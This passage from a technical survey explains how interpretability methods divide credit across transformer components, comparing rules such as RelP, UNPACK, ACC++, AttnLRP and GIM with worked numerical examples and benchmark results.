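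A feature takes a weighted sum of the residual stream and outputs it unchanged if it exceeds a threshold, and zero otherwise. Once the attention patterns and normalizers are frozen, the sum splits exactly into contributions from earlier features and other sources. If one feature contributes 2 and another −1, and the threshold is below 1, the new feature's activation is 1, with 2 credited to the first feature and −1 to the second. The path from one feature to the next no longer passes through the original neurons, so there is no GELU to split.

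These are the credits a frozen gate would give if it were fully open. Like the ratio rule, transcoders have difficulty with suppression. The resulting graph contains only active features, so it does not show which inputs kept a feature below its threshold.

The drawback is that the features only approximate the MLP. Ameisen and colleagues trained up to 10 million features for an 18-layer model. When these features replaced the model's MLPs, the most likely next token matched the original model's on 50% of test prompts. The prompts were fairly hard, because they included only cases that the original model got right with less than 80% confidence.

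To study a single prompt, Ameisen and colleagues add the missing amounts back as error terms, so that every activation matches the original. The error terms have no inputs in the graph, so credit that reaches one cannot be traced further back. A perfect match on one prompt does not show that the features reach the answer in the same way as the original neurons. To check this, Ameisen and colleagues changed features and observed the downstream effects, which generally agreed with their graphs, with some deviations.

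### Circuits made of the original neurons

Arora and colleagues argue that researchers turned to learned features too early. They compared neurons with the features of sparse autoencoders (SAEs), which rewrite an activation as a sum of learned features without replacing the computation that produced it. With both kinds of unit, they looked for circuits in Llama 3.1 8B that make a verb agree with its subject, as in "The parents are". They kept the highest-scoring units and replaced the rest with their mean activations.

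Circuit size depended heavily on what counted as a neuron. Earlier studies had often used the entries of the MLP's output vector, after the second matrix has mixed the neurons together. Using the activations before that matrix made the circuits about 100 times smaller. When integrated gradients were used to score the units, circuits of neurons were still larger than circuits of SAE features. With relevance patching (RelP), the two were about the same size, and about 200 neurons reproduced the behaviour almost perfectly.

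RelP is attribution patching with a modified gradient. It freezes the normalizers and the GELU or SiLU gates, and it uses the equal split at gated products. Arora and colleagues also freeze the attention patterns.

The experiment showing RelP's advantage over integrated gradients compares two ways of propagating attribution through the whole network, not two ways of splitting SiLU. The two methods agree on a single activation function with a zero baseline. Arora and colleagues, however, apply integrated gradients to everything above a neuron at once, moving the neuron's activation from one value to another in ten steps and averaging the slope of the final logits. RelP applies a separate rule at each nonlinear operation and needs only one backward pass.

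The two methods also differ at a single neuron when the reference is another prompt. Suppose the pre-activation is 1 on the original prompt and −1 on the other. GELU's output differs by 1.000, and integrated gradients between the two prompts gives exactly that. The frozen gate from the original prompt gives 2 × 0.841 = 1.683, while the gate from the other prompt gives 2 × 0.159 = 0.317. Arora and colleagues' proof of completeness assumes a zero reference, so it does not cover this case. In practice, researchers take the gate from the run they patch into. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* patches activations from the normal prompt into a run on the altered one, so its gates come from the altered prompt. A full description of the rule has to include the direction of patching.

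*RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) tested how well the method predicts the results of actual patching, using 100 pairs of "Mary and John" prompts with the two names swapped. The table gives the correlation between predicted and measured effects for MLP outputs, where 1 is perfect.

| Model | True gradient | RelP |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.195 | 0.992 |
| GPT-2 large | 0.006 | 0.956 |
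| Pythia 410M | 0.501 | 0.948 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.910 | 0.952 |
| Qwen2 7B | 0.471 | 0.622 |

RelP did better on every model, but Rezaei Jafari and colleagues changed the rules for layer normalization and activation functions together, so the table doesn't separate their effects. The activation rule may account for much of the improvement, since Baroni and colleagues found that removing layer normalization from GPT-2 did not make attribution patching more accurate. A direct test would change one rule at a time in the same model.

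The improvement also depends on the size of the components. On the MIB benchmark, where the components are whole attention heads and MLPs, Arora and colleagues measured how far the performance of circuits of different sizes was from the full model's. In Llama 3.1, the average distance was 0.08 for both RelP and attribution patching with the true gradient, and 0.10 for the better of two versions of integrated gradients. The evidence for the modified rules is therefore stronger for individual neurons than for large components.

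Arora and colleagues also traced how Llama 3.1 8B Instruct names the capital of the state containing Dallas. The circuit had 257 neurons, from which they picked 23 with especially meaningful descriptions. These fell into six groups, including "Texas" and "say a capital", that matched the groups in earlier transcoder work on a different model. The match is suggestive, but it is weaker evidence because the neurons were selected by hand. Changing a group's activations altered the model's top answer for every group except "state". On most of 50 such questions, changing a single neuron in the "say a capital" group switched the answer from the capital to the state.

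## Splitting query–key scores

Arora and colleagues freeze the attention patterns when they trace neurons, so their circuits show what each head copied but not why it attended where it did. Explaining where a head attends requires splitting the query–key score, the dot product that softmax turns into an attention weight.

### The table of pairs

Suppose the query at one position and the key at another are each a sum of two parts. If we omit the scaling factor √d, the score is the sum of four dot products, one for each pair of a query part and a key part.

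| | Key part 1 | Key part 2 | Row total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Query part 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Query part 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Column total | 3 | 3 | 6 |

With frozen normalizers, the table's entries add up exactly to the score, whatever the table's size. Forty query parts and forty key parts, for example, give 1,600 entries. We need to choose how to divide the entries only if we want one number per source. Suppose source 1 is an attention head that wrote to both positions, supplying the first query part and the first key part, and source 2 supplied the other parts. The entry 1 belongs to source 1, but the entries 3 and 2 each involve both sources.

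| Rule | Entries credited to source 1 | Source 1 | Source 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part-alone, each source in turn | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Query side (row totals) | 1 + 3 | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| Key side (column totals) | 1 + 2 | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Shapley split | 1 + ½(3 + 2) | 3.5 | 2.5 | 6 |
| Removal | 1 + 3 + 2 | 6 | 5 | 11 |

The Shapley split is always the average of the query-side and key-side credits, because each cross term appears in one source's row total and the other's column total. Integrated gradients from zero gives the same credits, and gradient times input gives credits twice as large, 7 and 5. Because a score has only pairwise interactions, splitting one source into smaller parts doesn't change the Shapley credits of the others.

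All this assumes that a head's outputs at the two positions count as one source. If they count as separate sources, every entry in the table involves two sources, and the part-alone credit is always zero.

### Which cross terms to count

CD-T, Hsu and colleagues' method, multiplies the relevant part of the query by the relevant part of the key and puts the rest of the score in the remainder. If source 1 is the relevant part, the relevant score is 1 and the remainder is 5.

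This rule omits most when the relevant part sits at a single position, as in CD-T's best circuit for the name task. The hand-found circuit for this task contains S-inhibition heads, which write to the last position of the prompt. Their output changes the queries of the name mover heads, which then attend to "Mary" instead of "John" and copy that name to the output. If the relevant part is an S-inhibition head's output at the last position, only that position has a relevant query or key. The published equations therefore give a relevant score of zero between the last position and "Mary". CD-T still ranks the heads in hand-found circuits well above most others, which suggests that the omission matters less in practice than this case implies.

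Chen and colleagues' method, UNPACK, treats the query and key sides separately. It divides one share of a head's credit in proportion to the row totals and an equal share in proportion to the column totals. Each set of totals adds up to the full score. In the example, source 1 gets 4/6 of the query share and 3/6 of the key share, or 7/12 of the credit that passes through the score. The Shapley split gives the same fraction, but UNPACK also records which side the credit came through.

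Separating query-side from key-side credit matters in the name circuit. Chen and colleagues ranked the earlier heads that feed the name movers on 100 prompts. The highest-ranked S-inhibition head had a median rank of 1 by query-side credit and appeared in every ranking. By key-side credit, its median rank was 10, and it appeared in only 48% of rankings. This agrees with the patching experiments that first established the circuit. Pooling the credit from queries, keys and values gave a median rank of 4. These rankings exclude first-layer heads, which receive high credit on almost any prompt. Including them changes the query-side rank from 1 to 3.

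A third approach makes the choice of cross terms part of the hypothesis. Jumelet and colleagues apply generalized contextual decomposition to the LSTM from the experiments on singular and plural verbs. An LSTM updates its memory at each word by multiplying the old memory by one gate and the new content by another. The method splits each gate and the new content into three parts, from the phrase under study, the words outside it and the biases, and splits the old memory into a phrase part and an outside part. This gives 3 × 2 + 3 × 3 = 15 products, and an interaction set specifies which of them count toward the phrase.

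| Interaction set | Products that count |
|---|---|
| Original rule of Murdoch and colleagues | Phrase with phrase; phrase with bias |
| Phrase (IN) | The same, plus phrase content with an outside gate, and bias with bias at the phrase's own words |
| Biases only (INTERCEPT*) | The same kinds as IN, with bias with bias at every word; all words count as outside and the initial state as inside |
| Phrase without biases (¬INTERCEPT) | Phrase with phrase; phrase content with an outside gate |

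The last three sets produced the three columns of verb results given earlier, in the same order.

The original rule counts five of the 15 products, and IN counts eight at a word inside the phrase. Verb agreement is the reason Jumelet and colleagues count phrase content that passes through an outside gate. In "The boys near the car greet", the form of the verb depends only on "boys", but the words in between determine when the model needs that information. Discarding every product that involves those words would discard part of what "boys" contributed. They still exclude outside content that the phrase gates, in line with the signal-takes-all rule.

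A query–key score has no such asymmetry, because the query and the key both help to select a position and the head copies neither. The idea of an interaction set still applies. Counting only the 1 gives source 1 the part-alone credit, and adding both cross terms to it gives the removal credit. Adding only the 3 suits a hypothesis about how source 1 changed what the head attends to from the query position, and adding only the 2 suits one about how source 1 made the key position a better match.

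### Terms that raise every score equally

Softmax depends only on the differences between scores, so adding the same amount to every source position's score doesn't change the attention pattern. Suppose the table above describes position A, and the same query is scored against a different key at position B.

| | A, key part 1 | A, key part 2 | B, key part 1 | B, key part 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
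| Query part 1 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Query part 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |

The scores are 6 and 3, so with only these two positions, A gets 95% of the attention. The 1 and the 2 appear at both positions, so the difference in scores comes entirely from the 3, which pairs query part 1 with key part 2. At position A, the key-side credits are 3 for each source. Comparing the two positions changes them to 0 and 3, and changes the query-side credits from 4 and 2 to 3 and 0. A large entry in the table may therefore have no effect on where the head attends.

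In GPT-2, the product of the query with the key bias is the same at all source positions, so it cancels in the softmax and never affects the attention pattern. The query bias does affect the pattern, because its product with the key varies across source positions. In models with rotary position embeddings, which rotate queries and keys by an angle that depends on position, the key-bias term also varies, so it does not cancel.

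Methods remove the shared part in different ways. To measure how strongly one component influences a later head, Chen and colleagues take the standard deviation of the component's key-side contribution across source positions, which is zero if the contribution is the same everywhere. They compared this measure with the rise in prediction error after subtracting the component's output from the input of later attention blocks. In five Pythia models with 160 million to 6.9 billion parameters, the average rank correlation within a layer was between 0.72 and 0.86. However, their credit calculation divides the full score at each position, including the shared part. In the example, it would still give source 1 half of the key-side credit at A, although source 1's key part does not favour A over B.

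Franco and Crovella (2025), in *Pinpointing Attention-Causal Communication in Language Models*, replace the attention weight with a linear function. Their poster on the work, *Why do attention heads attend where they do?*, calls it relative attention and defines it as the score at one position minus the average score at the others:

rᵢⱼ = sᵢⱼ − [1/(n − 1)] Σₘ≠ⱼ sᵢₘ,

where n is the number of positions that position i can attend to. In the example, the relative attention of A is 6 − 3 = 3, and terms with the same value at both positions drop out. Because the function is linear, it splits exactly among the entries of the table. It is also positive whenever the attention weight exceeds 1/n, the weight that uniform attention would give.

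### Attributing scores to pairs of features

One can also keep the table and read it directly. *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models* (2025) does this for GPT-2's first layer, using only the model's weights to separate token effects, position effects and mixed effects.

In *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (2025), Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic use learned features to extend the approach to all layers. They use sparse autoencoders to write the residual stream at each position as a sum of features, a bias and an error. Multiplying out the query and the key then gives one term for each pair of query and key features, plus terms for the biases and errors. With linearized normalization, the terms add up to the score, and a researcher reads them in order of size.

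The method explains attention patterns, which earlier attribution graphs froze and left unexplained. Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model, completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The earlier graph for this prompt showed little more than a strong connection from the first "Sally" to the output. The feature pairs show why the heads attended to that token. Some pairs increase attention to any name, and others specifically increase attention to the name of an aunt or uncle.

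To test this, Kamath and colleagues chose roughly 3–10% of the model's heads and removed the "name of aunt or uncle" features from the keys at "Sally", leaving the values alone. The model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted generic aunt names. They suspect they needed so many heads because of self-repair. When they froze the attention patterns of the other heads, fewer than half as many heads were enough.

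A single number per feature would not show which query features match which key features. In a variant with "Aunt Mary Sue", the query's "Mary" feature at the second "Mary" matches a key feature for the token after "Mary". Separately, query and key features for the name of an aunt or uncle match each other. The cross terms between these two matches are weak. With invented numbers, the table of scores might have rows (5, 0) and (0, 5). Its row and column totals are all 5, but they would also be 5 if every entry were 2.5. The totals are therefore the same whether there are two separate matches or both query features match both key features equally.

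In another example, what matters is whether a pair raises or lowers the score. When asked whether a banana is yellow, the model uses two groups of heads, which Kamath and colleagues call concordance heads and discordance heads. The pair of "banana" and "yellow" raises the scores of concordance heads and lowers those of discordance heads, while "banana" and "red" do the opposite. Because the effect of "banana" depends on the color it is paired with, no fixed credit for "banana" could express it. Replacing "yellow" with "red" in the queries of these heads changed the model's answer from yes to no. The same heads helped to check sums such as 18 + 5 = 23.

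On a multiple-choice question, the query bias paired with "correct answer" features in the keys, which suggests that the heads tend to attend to correct answers on any prompt. Features indicating a multiple-choice question strengthened this tendency. UNPACK drops the attention biases, so it would miss the bias's contribution.

Kamath and colleagues point out several limits:

- The method explains individual scores but not the competition between positions. The terms for every position are available, but finding the ones that suppressed attention still takes manual inspection.
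- Rotary embeddings add position information that is not in the residual stream, so the basic formula needs an extension. The "Sally" analysis leaves position out.
- Error terms can hide the source of a feature. In the multiple-choice example, they made it impossible to trace in detail how the model computed the "correct answer" features.

The tables are also large. With 100 active features at each position, one score has 10,000 feature pairs, and every head has its own score for every pair of positions. Kamath and colleagues narrow the search by computing how much each head contributes to a connection in the graph, then examining the scores of the heads that contribute most.

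### Low-dimensional query–key subspaces

The head's own weights offer another way to shrink the table. If W is the matrix that combines a head's query and key weights, the score between positions i and j is xᵢᵀWxⱼ. A singular value decomposition writes W as a sum of simple matrices, which turns the score into

sᵢⱼ = Σₖ σₖ (xᵢ · uₖ)(xⱼ · vₖ),

where the query directions uₖ are at right angles to one another, as are the key directions vₖ, and σₖ is the strength of each pair. GPT-2 small has 64 such pairs per head. Each query direction interacts with only one key direction, so a 64-by-64 table of directions has nonzero entries only on its diagonal. This removes the cross terms between directions but not those between sources, since many components contribute to each coordinate.

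Franco and Crovella (2024), in *Sparse Attention Decomposition Applied to Circuit Tracing*, found that a few of the 64 terms usually account for the score. They treat the largest set of terms whose sum is zero or less as noise. If the terms are 8, 5, 1, 1, −2 and −1, the last four are noise, and the other two sum to 13, which approximates the true score of 12. On prompts from the name task, 20 or fewer terms usually remained, and often only two or three. A head that attends to the previous token mostly used a single term, while one that detects repeated tokens used many, as expected if it has to compare whole embeddings. Scores on ordinary web text were also sparse.

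Keeping only these directions made an S-inhibition head stand out clearly as a contributor to the name movers. With all 64 directions, many earlier heads seemed to contribute, and the known connections did not stand out. Franco and Crovella also removed individual signals from the residual stream, which usually made the model worse at the task even though the altered vector had a cosine similarity above 0.999 with the original. The heads linked by the most frequent connections in their trace matched the hand-found circuit with a precision of 0.52 and a recall of 0.69.

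Their division of credit is less satisfactory. They give each side a factor of √σₖ and say this shares the contribution equally. Suppose σₖ = 4 and the query and key coordinates are 3 and 1. The score is 12, but the contributions sum to 6 on the query side and 2 on the key side. We can use these numbers to rank the heads that wrote to one position, but they aren't shares of the score.

The 2025 version by Franco and Crovella splits relative attention instead, and looks for the smallest set of components and directions without which the head would not have attended to the position. But relative attention counts every competing position equally. Suppose three positions score 6, 5 and −10, and one term supplies the whole −10 at the third. That term accounts for 5 of the 8.5 units of relative attention at the first position. Yet removing it would lower the first position's attention weight only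 from 0.731 to 0.730, because the third position gets almost no weight with or without the term.

Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, address this in a successor called ACC++. Each candidate is now one component writing in one direction. On the query side, the candidates' contributions add up exactly to the scores at all source positions, and the same holds on the key side. A separate search on each side therefore uses row totals or column totals and never needs to divide a cross term. ACC++ then ranks the candidates by applying integrated gradients to the attention weight itself. For a candidate that contributes cₘ to the score at each position m, the credit for attention to position j is

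∫₀¹ pⱼ(t) [cⱼ − Σₘ cₘ pₘ(t)] dt,

where pₘ(t) is the attention weight on position m when all the scores are multiplied by t. If the candidate contributes equally everywhere, the bracket is zero and so is its credit.

In the example with scores 6, 5 and −10, this lowers the third position's share of the credit from 59% to about 28%, which is still far more than its effect on the weight justifies. The share remains high because the path starts from uniform attention, where the third position's score does affect the weight. ACC++ partly corrects for this by removing candidates in order of credit and recomputing the true weight each time, until the weight falls below a threshold.

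The table compares the average size of the circuits for the name task.

| Model | Components, 2025 method | Components, ACC++ | Connections, 2025 method | Connections, ACC++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 688 | 87 | 7,086 | 215 |
| GPT-2 small | 205 | 85 | 639 | 154 |
| Pythia 160M | 123 | 76 | 354 | 147 |

The smaller circuits matched reference circuits about as well as the larger ones, so much of what they left out was probably noise. The comparison does not show whether the new candidates or the new treatment of softmax made the circuits smaller. Circuit size also depends on the threshold, which Franco and colleagues set by a rule of thumb at 1.5 to 2.5 times the weight under uniform attention.

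Most ACC++ signals use a single direction, which makes them easier to describe. Franco and colleagues had a language model describe each signal from passages where it was strong, then tested whether a judge model matched the description to such passages more often than to random ones. The descriptions passed this test for 63% of signals in GPT-2 small, 50% in Pythia and 31% in Gemma.

The signals also show differences that a list of heads would not. In GPT-2, the circuits for the name task fall into two groups, depending on which name comes first. One name mover head belongs to both groups but receives different signals in each. It responds to a signal automatically described as "second item in a parallel pair", which marks the correct name, when the repeated name comes first. When the correct name comes first, that signal would mark the wrong one, and the head relies on more general cues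 about sentence structure. In Pythia, the circuits group by the wording of the prompt instead.

Singular directions are a convenient set of parts, but the network need not use them as its features. They are always at right angles to each other, so they can match several features only if those features are nearly at right angles. *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features* (2026) gives conditions under which the match provably occurs in a small model, and finds the predicted effects in GPT-2 and Pythia. ACC++ can identify an MLP's output as the reason a head attended to a token, but it doesn't trace what caused that output.

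## Splitting softmax and the product of attention weights and values

Carrying the split query–key scores through softmax and the multiplication of attention weights by values requires two rules. The rule for softmax divides each weight among the sources that contributed to the scores, and the rule for the multiplication divides credit between the weight and the value.

An attention head that can attend to two positions illustrates both the softmax and the product. Source B sets the scores to 4 and 0, so the weights are 0.982 and 0.018. Source A supplies a value of 1 at the first position, and the value at the second is 0. The output is 0.982 × 1 = 0.982. Without A, the output would be 0. If B were removed instead, both scores would be 0, so the head would attend equally to both positions and output 0.5.

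### Dividing a weight among parts of the scores

Suppose B consists of two earlier heads, which contribute 3 and 1 to the first position's score. The table shows how the weight of 0.982 is divided between them.

| Rule | Head contributing 3 | Head contributing 1 | Assigned to neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freezing | 0 | 0 | 0.982 |
| Part-alone, with 3 as the relevant part | 0.953 | 0.029 | 0 |
| Shapley split | 0.352 | 0.130 | 0.500 |
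| Integrated gradients from zero | 0.362 | 0.121 | 0.500 |
| Gradient times input | 0.053 | 0.018 | 0.911 |
| The same, with the slope taken at temperature 2 | 0.315 | 0.105 | 0.562 |

Freezing avoids the problem by treating the attention weight as a constant. None of the weight is attributed to either head, and in the next step, the product of the weight and the value is attributed entirely to the value.

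Kersten and colleagues and Hsu and colleagues use the same part-alone formula:

relevant weights = softmax(relevant scores)

remaining weights = softmax(all scores) − softmax(relevant scores).

The head contributing 3 gets 0.953, the weight the position would have if that head's scores were the only ones. This includes the 0.5 that the position would get if every score were zero. Because softmax outputs sum to one, under this rule the relevant weights sum to one across positions and the remaining weights sum to zero, even when the relevant part contributes nothing to any score.

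The Shapley split and integrated gradients use zero scores as the baseline, where the weight is 0.5, so they divide only the remaining 0.482. With two positions, the weight depends only on the difference between the scores, so integrated gradients follows the ratio rule and divides the 0.482 three to one. With more positions, there is no single sum to divide, and the split requires an integral like the one in ACC++.

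### Gradient times input in AttnLRP

Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues (2024), in *AttnLRP*, extended layer-wise relevance propagation to softmax because the standard rules do not fit it. Earlier attempts, according to Achtibat and colleagues, suffered from numerical instability or left softmax out altogether. In their rule, if the credit Rⱼ has reached the weight aⱼ, the score sⱼ receives

sⱼ · (Rⱼ − aⱼ Σₘ Rₘ).

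Arras, Puri and colleagues (2025) prove in *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* that this is gradient times input. Softmax therefore needs no special code, since ordinary backpropagation already computes the slope. Their implementation modifies only a few operations in the forward pass and ran about 1.5 to 2 times as fast as the original.

The rule does not conserve credit. In the table, it assigns only 0.071 of the 0.982. Arras, Puri and colleagues justify the gap by noting that softmax has a nonzero output even when all its inputs are zero, and that this output can be regarded as a bias. Some of the credit then stays with the bias, as it does in a linear layer. In the example, this accounts for 0.5 of the missing credit but leaves 0.411 unexplained.

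The rest is linearization error. At a score of 4, the weight has almost reached its maximum, and its slope is only 0.982 × 0.018 = 0.018. Multiplying the slope by 4 gives 0.071, although setting the score to zero would lower the weight by 0.482. Linearization can also overestimate the effect. If both positions score 4, each weight is 0.5 and the slope is 0.25, so linearization credits the first score with 0.25 × 4 = 1 for its own weight, although setting that score to zero would lower the weight by only 0.482.

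*When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) suggests that both problems may make AttnLRP disagree with the effects of removing tokens. It calls the first problem structural bias. Softmax produces uniform attention by default, so uniform attention is not evidence about the input, but AttnLRP spreads credit over the positions as if it were.

Adding an arbitrary constant to every score also changes the credit each score receives, even though the weights stay the same. For example, scores of 4 and 0 produce the same weights as scores of 0 and −4. The total credit is 0.071 in both cases, but it goes to the first position's score in the first case and to the second position's score in the second. This is a problem only when different sources set the two scores.

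### Attention self-repair

The slope of softmax is also misleading when a head attends to several positions that hold the same information. Lowering one position's score shifts attention to the others, so the output hardly changes. Edin, Christensen and colleagues (2025) call this attention self-repair in *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation*, the newer version of the GIM paper.

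If three positions have scores 4, 4 and 0 and values 1, 1 and 0, the attention weights are 0.495, 0.495 and 0.009, and the output is 0.991. Setting either of the high scores to zero lowers the output by 0.009, so the two effects sum to 0.017. Setting both to zero makes the attention uniform and lowers the output by 0.324, about 19 times that sum. Someone who tested the high scores one at a time would conclude that neither matters.

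Gradients have the same weakness. Let gₖ be the slope of the model's output with respect to the weight on position k. The slope with respect to the score at position j is then

aⱼ Σₖ≠ⱼ aₖ(gⱼ − gₖ).

If all the positions with substantial weight contribute equally, the differences between them are zero. The remaining terms involve only positions with tiny weights, so the sum is close to zero however large gⱼ is. In the example, multiplying each high score by its slope gives 0.018, or 0.036 in total for the two.

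GIM leaves the forward pass unchanged but divides the scores by a temperature of 2 when it computes the slope of softmax in the backward pass. A higher temperature flattens the attention pattern. The third position's weight rises from 0.009 to 0.063, which makes its difference from the other two count for more. The credits for the two high scores then sum to 0.237, much closer to the joint effect of 0.324. (This puts the flattened weights into the slope formula above. An implementation that also differentiates the division by 2 would give half as much.)

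To find out how common self-repair is, Edin and colleagues looked at attention patterns that contain one of the most important 1% of weights. They counted a case of self-repair when at least two positions had weights above 0.01 and nearly equal slopes gₖ. Every input contained such cases, with averages of 65 to 1,200 per input depending on the model and dataset. These counts depend on the thresholds, but the effect is clear in Llama 3.2 1B, where removing the two largest scores together consistently changed the output more than the sum of the changes from removing each alone. The adjusted gradient also approximated the joint effect better than the ordinary gradient did.

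The full method also freezes the normalizers and halves the gradient at products. One measure on the MIB benchmark is the share of the model's task performance that a circuit retains, averaged over circuits of different sizes. GIM scored 2.13 on average, compared with 1.56 for a version of attribution patching with integrated gradients, the best of the other methods that had results on every task. A circuit can outperform the full model, and so score above 1, by leaving out components that work against the answer. The two methods were about equal on the benchmark's other measure, how closely the circuits match the full model. That measure ranks components by absolute score, so Edin and colleagues suggest that GIM's advantage may come from distinguishing helpful components from harmful ones.

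The temperature probably explains only a small part of this. Edin and colleagues removed each of the three changes in turn and repeated the token-replacement test on five models and six datasets, scoring tokens instead of components, which takes less compute. Restoring the ordinary softmax gradient made the results worse in 17 of the 30 combinations and better in nine, five of those nine with Qwen 1.5B. Most of the differences were small. Dropping the frozen normalizers or the halved gradients usually hurt the results more. The temperature of 2 was also chosen using results for Gemma 2 2B on two of the six datasets, so those two are not an independent test.

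The joint effect is the right target for a source that writes to the query, because such a source can alter every score at once. But a source that writes to a single key changes only one score, so self-repair would happen in the real model too. GIM assumes that all the interacting scores always change together. Edin and colleagues call this assumption naive, but explain that in deep models it is very difficult to trace which scores a change in an early layer would affect.

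### Dividing weight times value

The next table shows each rule applied to the whole head, again with sources A and B. The two backward methods split the credit for the product equally between the weight and the value, then pass the weight's half through softmax.

| Rule | A, source of the value | B, source of the scores | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freezing | 0.982 | 0 | 0.982 |
| Part-alone, each source in turn | 0.500 | 0 | 0.500 |
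| Shapley split | 0.741 | 0.241 | 0.982 |
| Integrated gradients from zero | 0.831 | 0.151 | 0.982 |
| Removal | 0.982 | 0.482 | 1.464 |
| AttnLRP | 0.491 | 0.035 | 0.526 |
| GIM | 0.491 | 0.210 | 0.701 |

Part-alone gives A only 0.5 because A contributes nothing to the scores, and softmax gives uniform weights when every score is zero. A loses more credit in longer texts. With 100 positions, each gets a weight of 0.01, so A would get 0.01 however strongly the head attended to it. Two positions with the same value would get the same credit even if one had 98% of the attention and the other had 1%.

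This can easily happen in CD-T, because Hsu and colleagues multiply only relevant weights by relevant values. If the head under study changes the content at one position but not where later heads attend, the scores that select this content are in the remainder. The relevant part then passes through the later heads as if they attended uniformly. CD-T still recovers circuits found by hand well, perhaps because much of the relevant part travels along the residual stream and bypasses the attention blocks.

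Freezing the attention weights gives A all the credit, so it is the signal-takes-all rule with the value as the signal, as Arras, Puri and colleagues point out. The case for that rule comes from LSTMs, whose gates Arras and colleagues treated in 2019 as controls that get no credit. Besides the film-review test, they trained very small LSTMs with a single memory cell to add two marked numbers in a sequence. The correlation between the credits and the numbers was above 0.999 under signal-takes-all, but under the equal split it was 0.29 for the first number and 0.51 for the second.

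The same study also contains evidence against the rule. The rule's results on the arithmetic tasks got worse when the LSTM had more memory cells, and Arras and colleagues suggest that the gates had begun to store the numbers too. In another experiment, an agent moves along a line and collects coins, which earn a reward only after it has picked up a moneybag. The LSTM that predicted the reward kept the moneybag in memory and used it to open the gate for counting coins. Signal-takes-all gave the moneybag no credit, while the equal split and the ratio rule both detected it.

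Attention often resembles the moneybag case, because the model's main computation can be selecting which position to copy from. In the "Mary and John" circuit, for example, freezing the name movers' attention patterns blocks the path through which the S-inhibition heads act. For this reason, both AttnLRP and GIM send credit through the attention weights. Freezing is still reasonable for finding out what a head copied.

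The equal split also has a weakness, because it treats an absent weight as zero when absent scores produce a uniform weight. Suppose A supplies a value of 1 at both positions. The output is 1 wherever the head attends, so B makes no difference. Freezing, the Shapley split and integrated gradients all give A the full 1 and B nothing. AttnLRP and GIM also give B nothing, but they give A only 0.5. The other half goes to the weights, and softmax passes none of it on to the scores, so neither A nor B receives it.

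When only one position holds the content, the problem shrinks as the text gets longer. With 100 positions and a weight of 0.98 on the first, the Shapley split gives ½(0.01 + 0.98) = 0.495 to A and 0.485 to B, which is almost equal. But the loss in the softmax step remains, and a longer text does not help when many positions carry the same value.

GIM halves the gradient to avoid counting a source twice when it feeds both factors of a product. In this example, A feeds only the value and B feeds only the scores, so neither would be counted twice. Halving gives A 0.491, although removing A would lower the output by 0.982. Edin and colleagues acknowledge that dividing by two is too coarse when a component feeds one factor more than the other.

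In tests on real models, whether freezing or the equal split works better depends on the model and the measure of success.

### The product of query, key and value

Without softmax, a head's output would be a product of three factors, query × key × value. Some models use this linear attention because it takes less compute on long texts. You et al. consider the factors 2, 3 and 4, whose product is 24. The product is zero if any factor is zero, so the Shapley split gives each factor a third of the credit. Splitting the credit equally between the two inputs of each multiplication gives a different answer, which depends on the order of the multiplications.

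| Rule | Query, 2 | Key, 3 | Value, 4 | Methods that divide credit in a similar way |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley split or integrated gradients | 8 | 8 | 8 | UNPACK |
| Halving, with query × key computed first | 6 | 6 | 12 | AttnLRP, GIM |
| Halving, with key × value computed first | 12 | 6 | 6 | AttnLRP on regrouped linear attention |
| Freezing the pattern | 0 | 0 | 24 | DePass, TransformerLRP |

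Each of the four rows adds up to 24. Only the division into thirds treats all the factors in the table alike, but whether a query should get as much credit as a value is the same question that came up earlier with gates and content.

Softmax changes the Shapley figures because a value still produces some output when the query or key is absent. Suppose B's score of 4 is the product of a query of 2 and a key of 2 from separate sources. A alone accounts for 0.5 of the output, and the other 0.482 requires A, the query and the key together. Splitting that 0.482 equally among them brings A's share to 0.661 and gives the query and key 0.161 each. In a long text with the content at one position, A alone produces close to zero output, and the shares approach a third each.

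You et al. tested the effect of grouping on two networks with linear attention that classify images of handwritten digits. The networks had the same weights and computed the same function, but multiplied the queries, keys and values in different orders. The correlation between AttnLRP's credits for the two networks was 0.79. For integrated gradients it was exactly 1, because that method depends only on the function a network computes.

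Even where the two networks agreed, the credits did not match the effects of removing pixels. The correlation with those effects was −0.37 for integrated gradients, while for AttnLRP it was 0.07 for one network and −0.07 for the other. In an ordinary transformer, one cannot regroup the two multiplications in this way because softmax comes between them. Repeated halving therefore always starts by giving half of the credit to the value, simply because the model multiplies by the value last.

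## Carrying the parts through a whole network

Local rules decompose a whole network when each step's output becomes the next step's input. For example, one module turns a relevant part and remainder (β₁, γ₁) into (β₂, γ₂), and the next turns those into (β₃, γ₃). A residual connection adds each part of a block's output to the matching part of the stream. In the backward direction, each step sums the credit a component receives from all the later components it fed, then divides the total among that component's inputs.

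If every step preserves the sum, the whole chain does too, whichever rules the steps use. Completeness therefore imposes only one condition on each step, and many divisions satisfy it. Suppose a signal of 8 passes through three gates in a row, each with the value 1, so the output is 8. If the signal takes all the credit at every gate, it gets 8. If the credit is split equally at every gate, working backward from the output, the last gate gets 4, the middle one 2, the first one 1 and the signal 1. The Shapley split of the whole product gives each of the four factors 2. The equal split is the Shapley split for a single gate, so applying Shapley's rule at every step does not produce the Shapley split of the whole network.

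Small losses of credit also build up across layers. *Layer-wise Target Propagation* uses the gradient for softmax, which is not a complete rule. On 200 factual prompts, each layer absorbed only about 2.3% of the credit, but at the input the average gap between the total credit and the logit was 73% of the logit.

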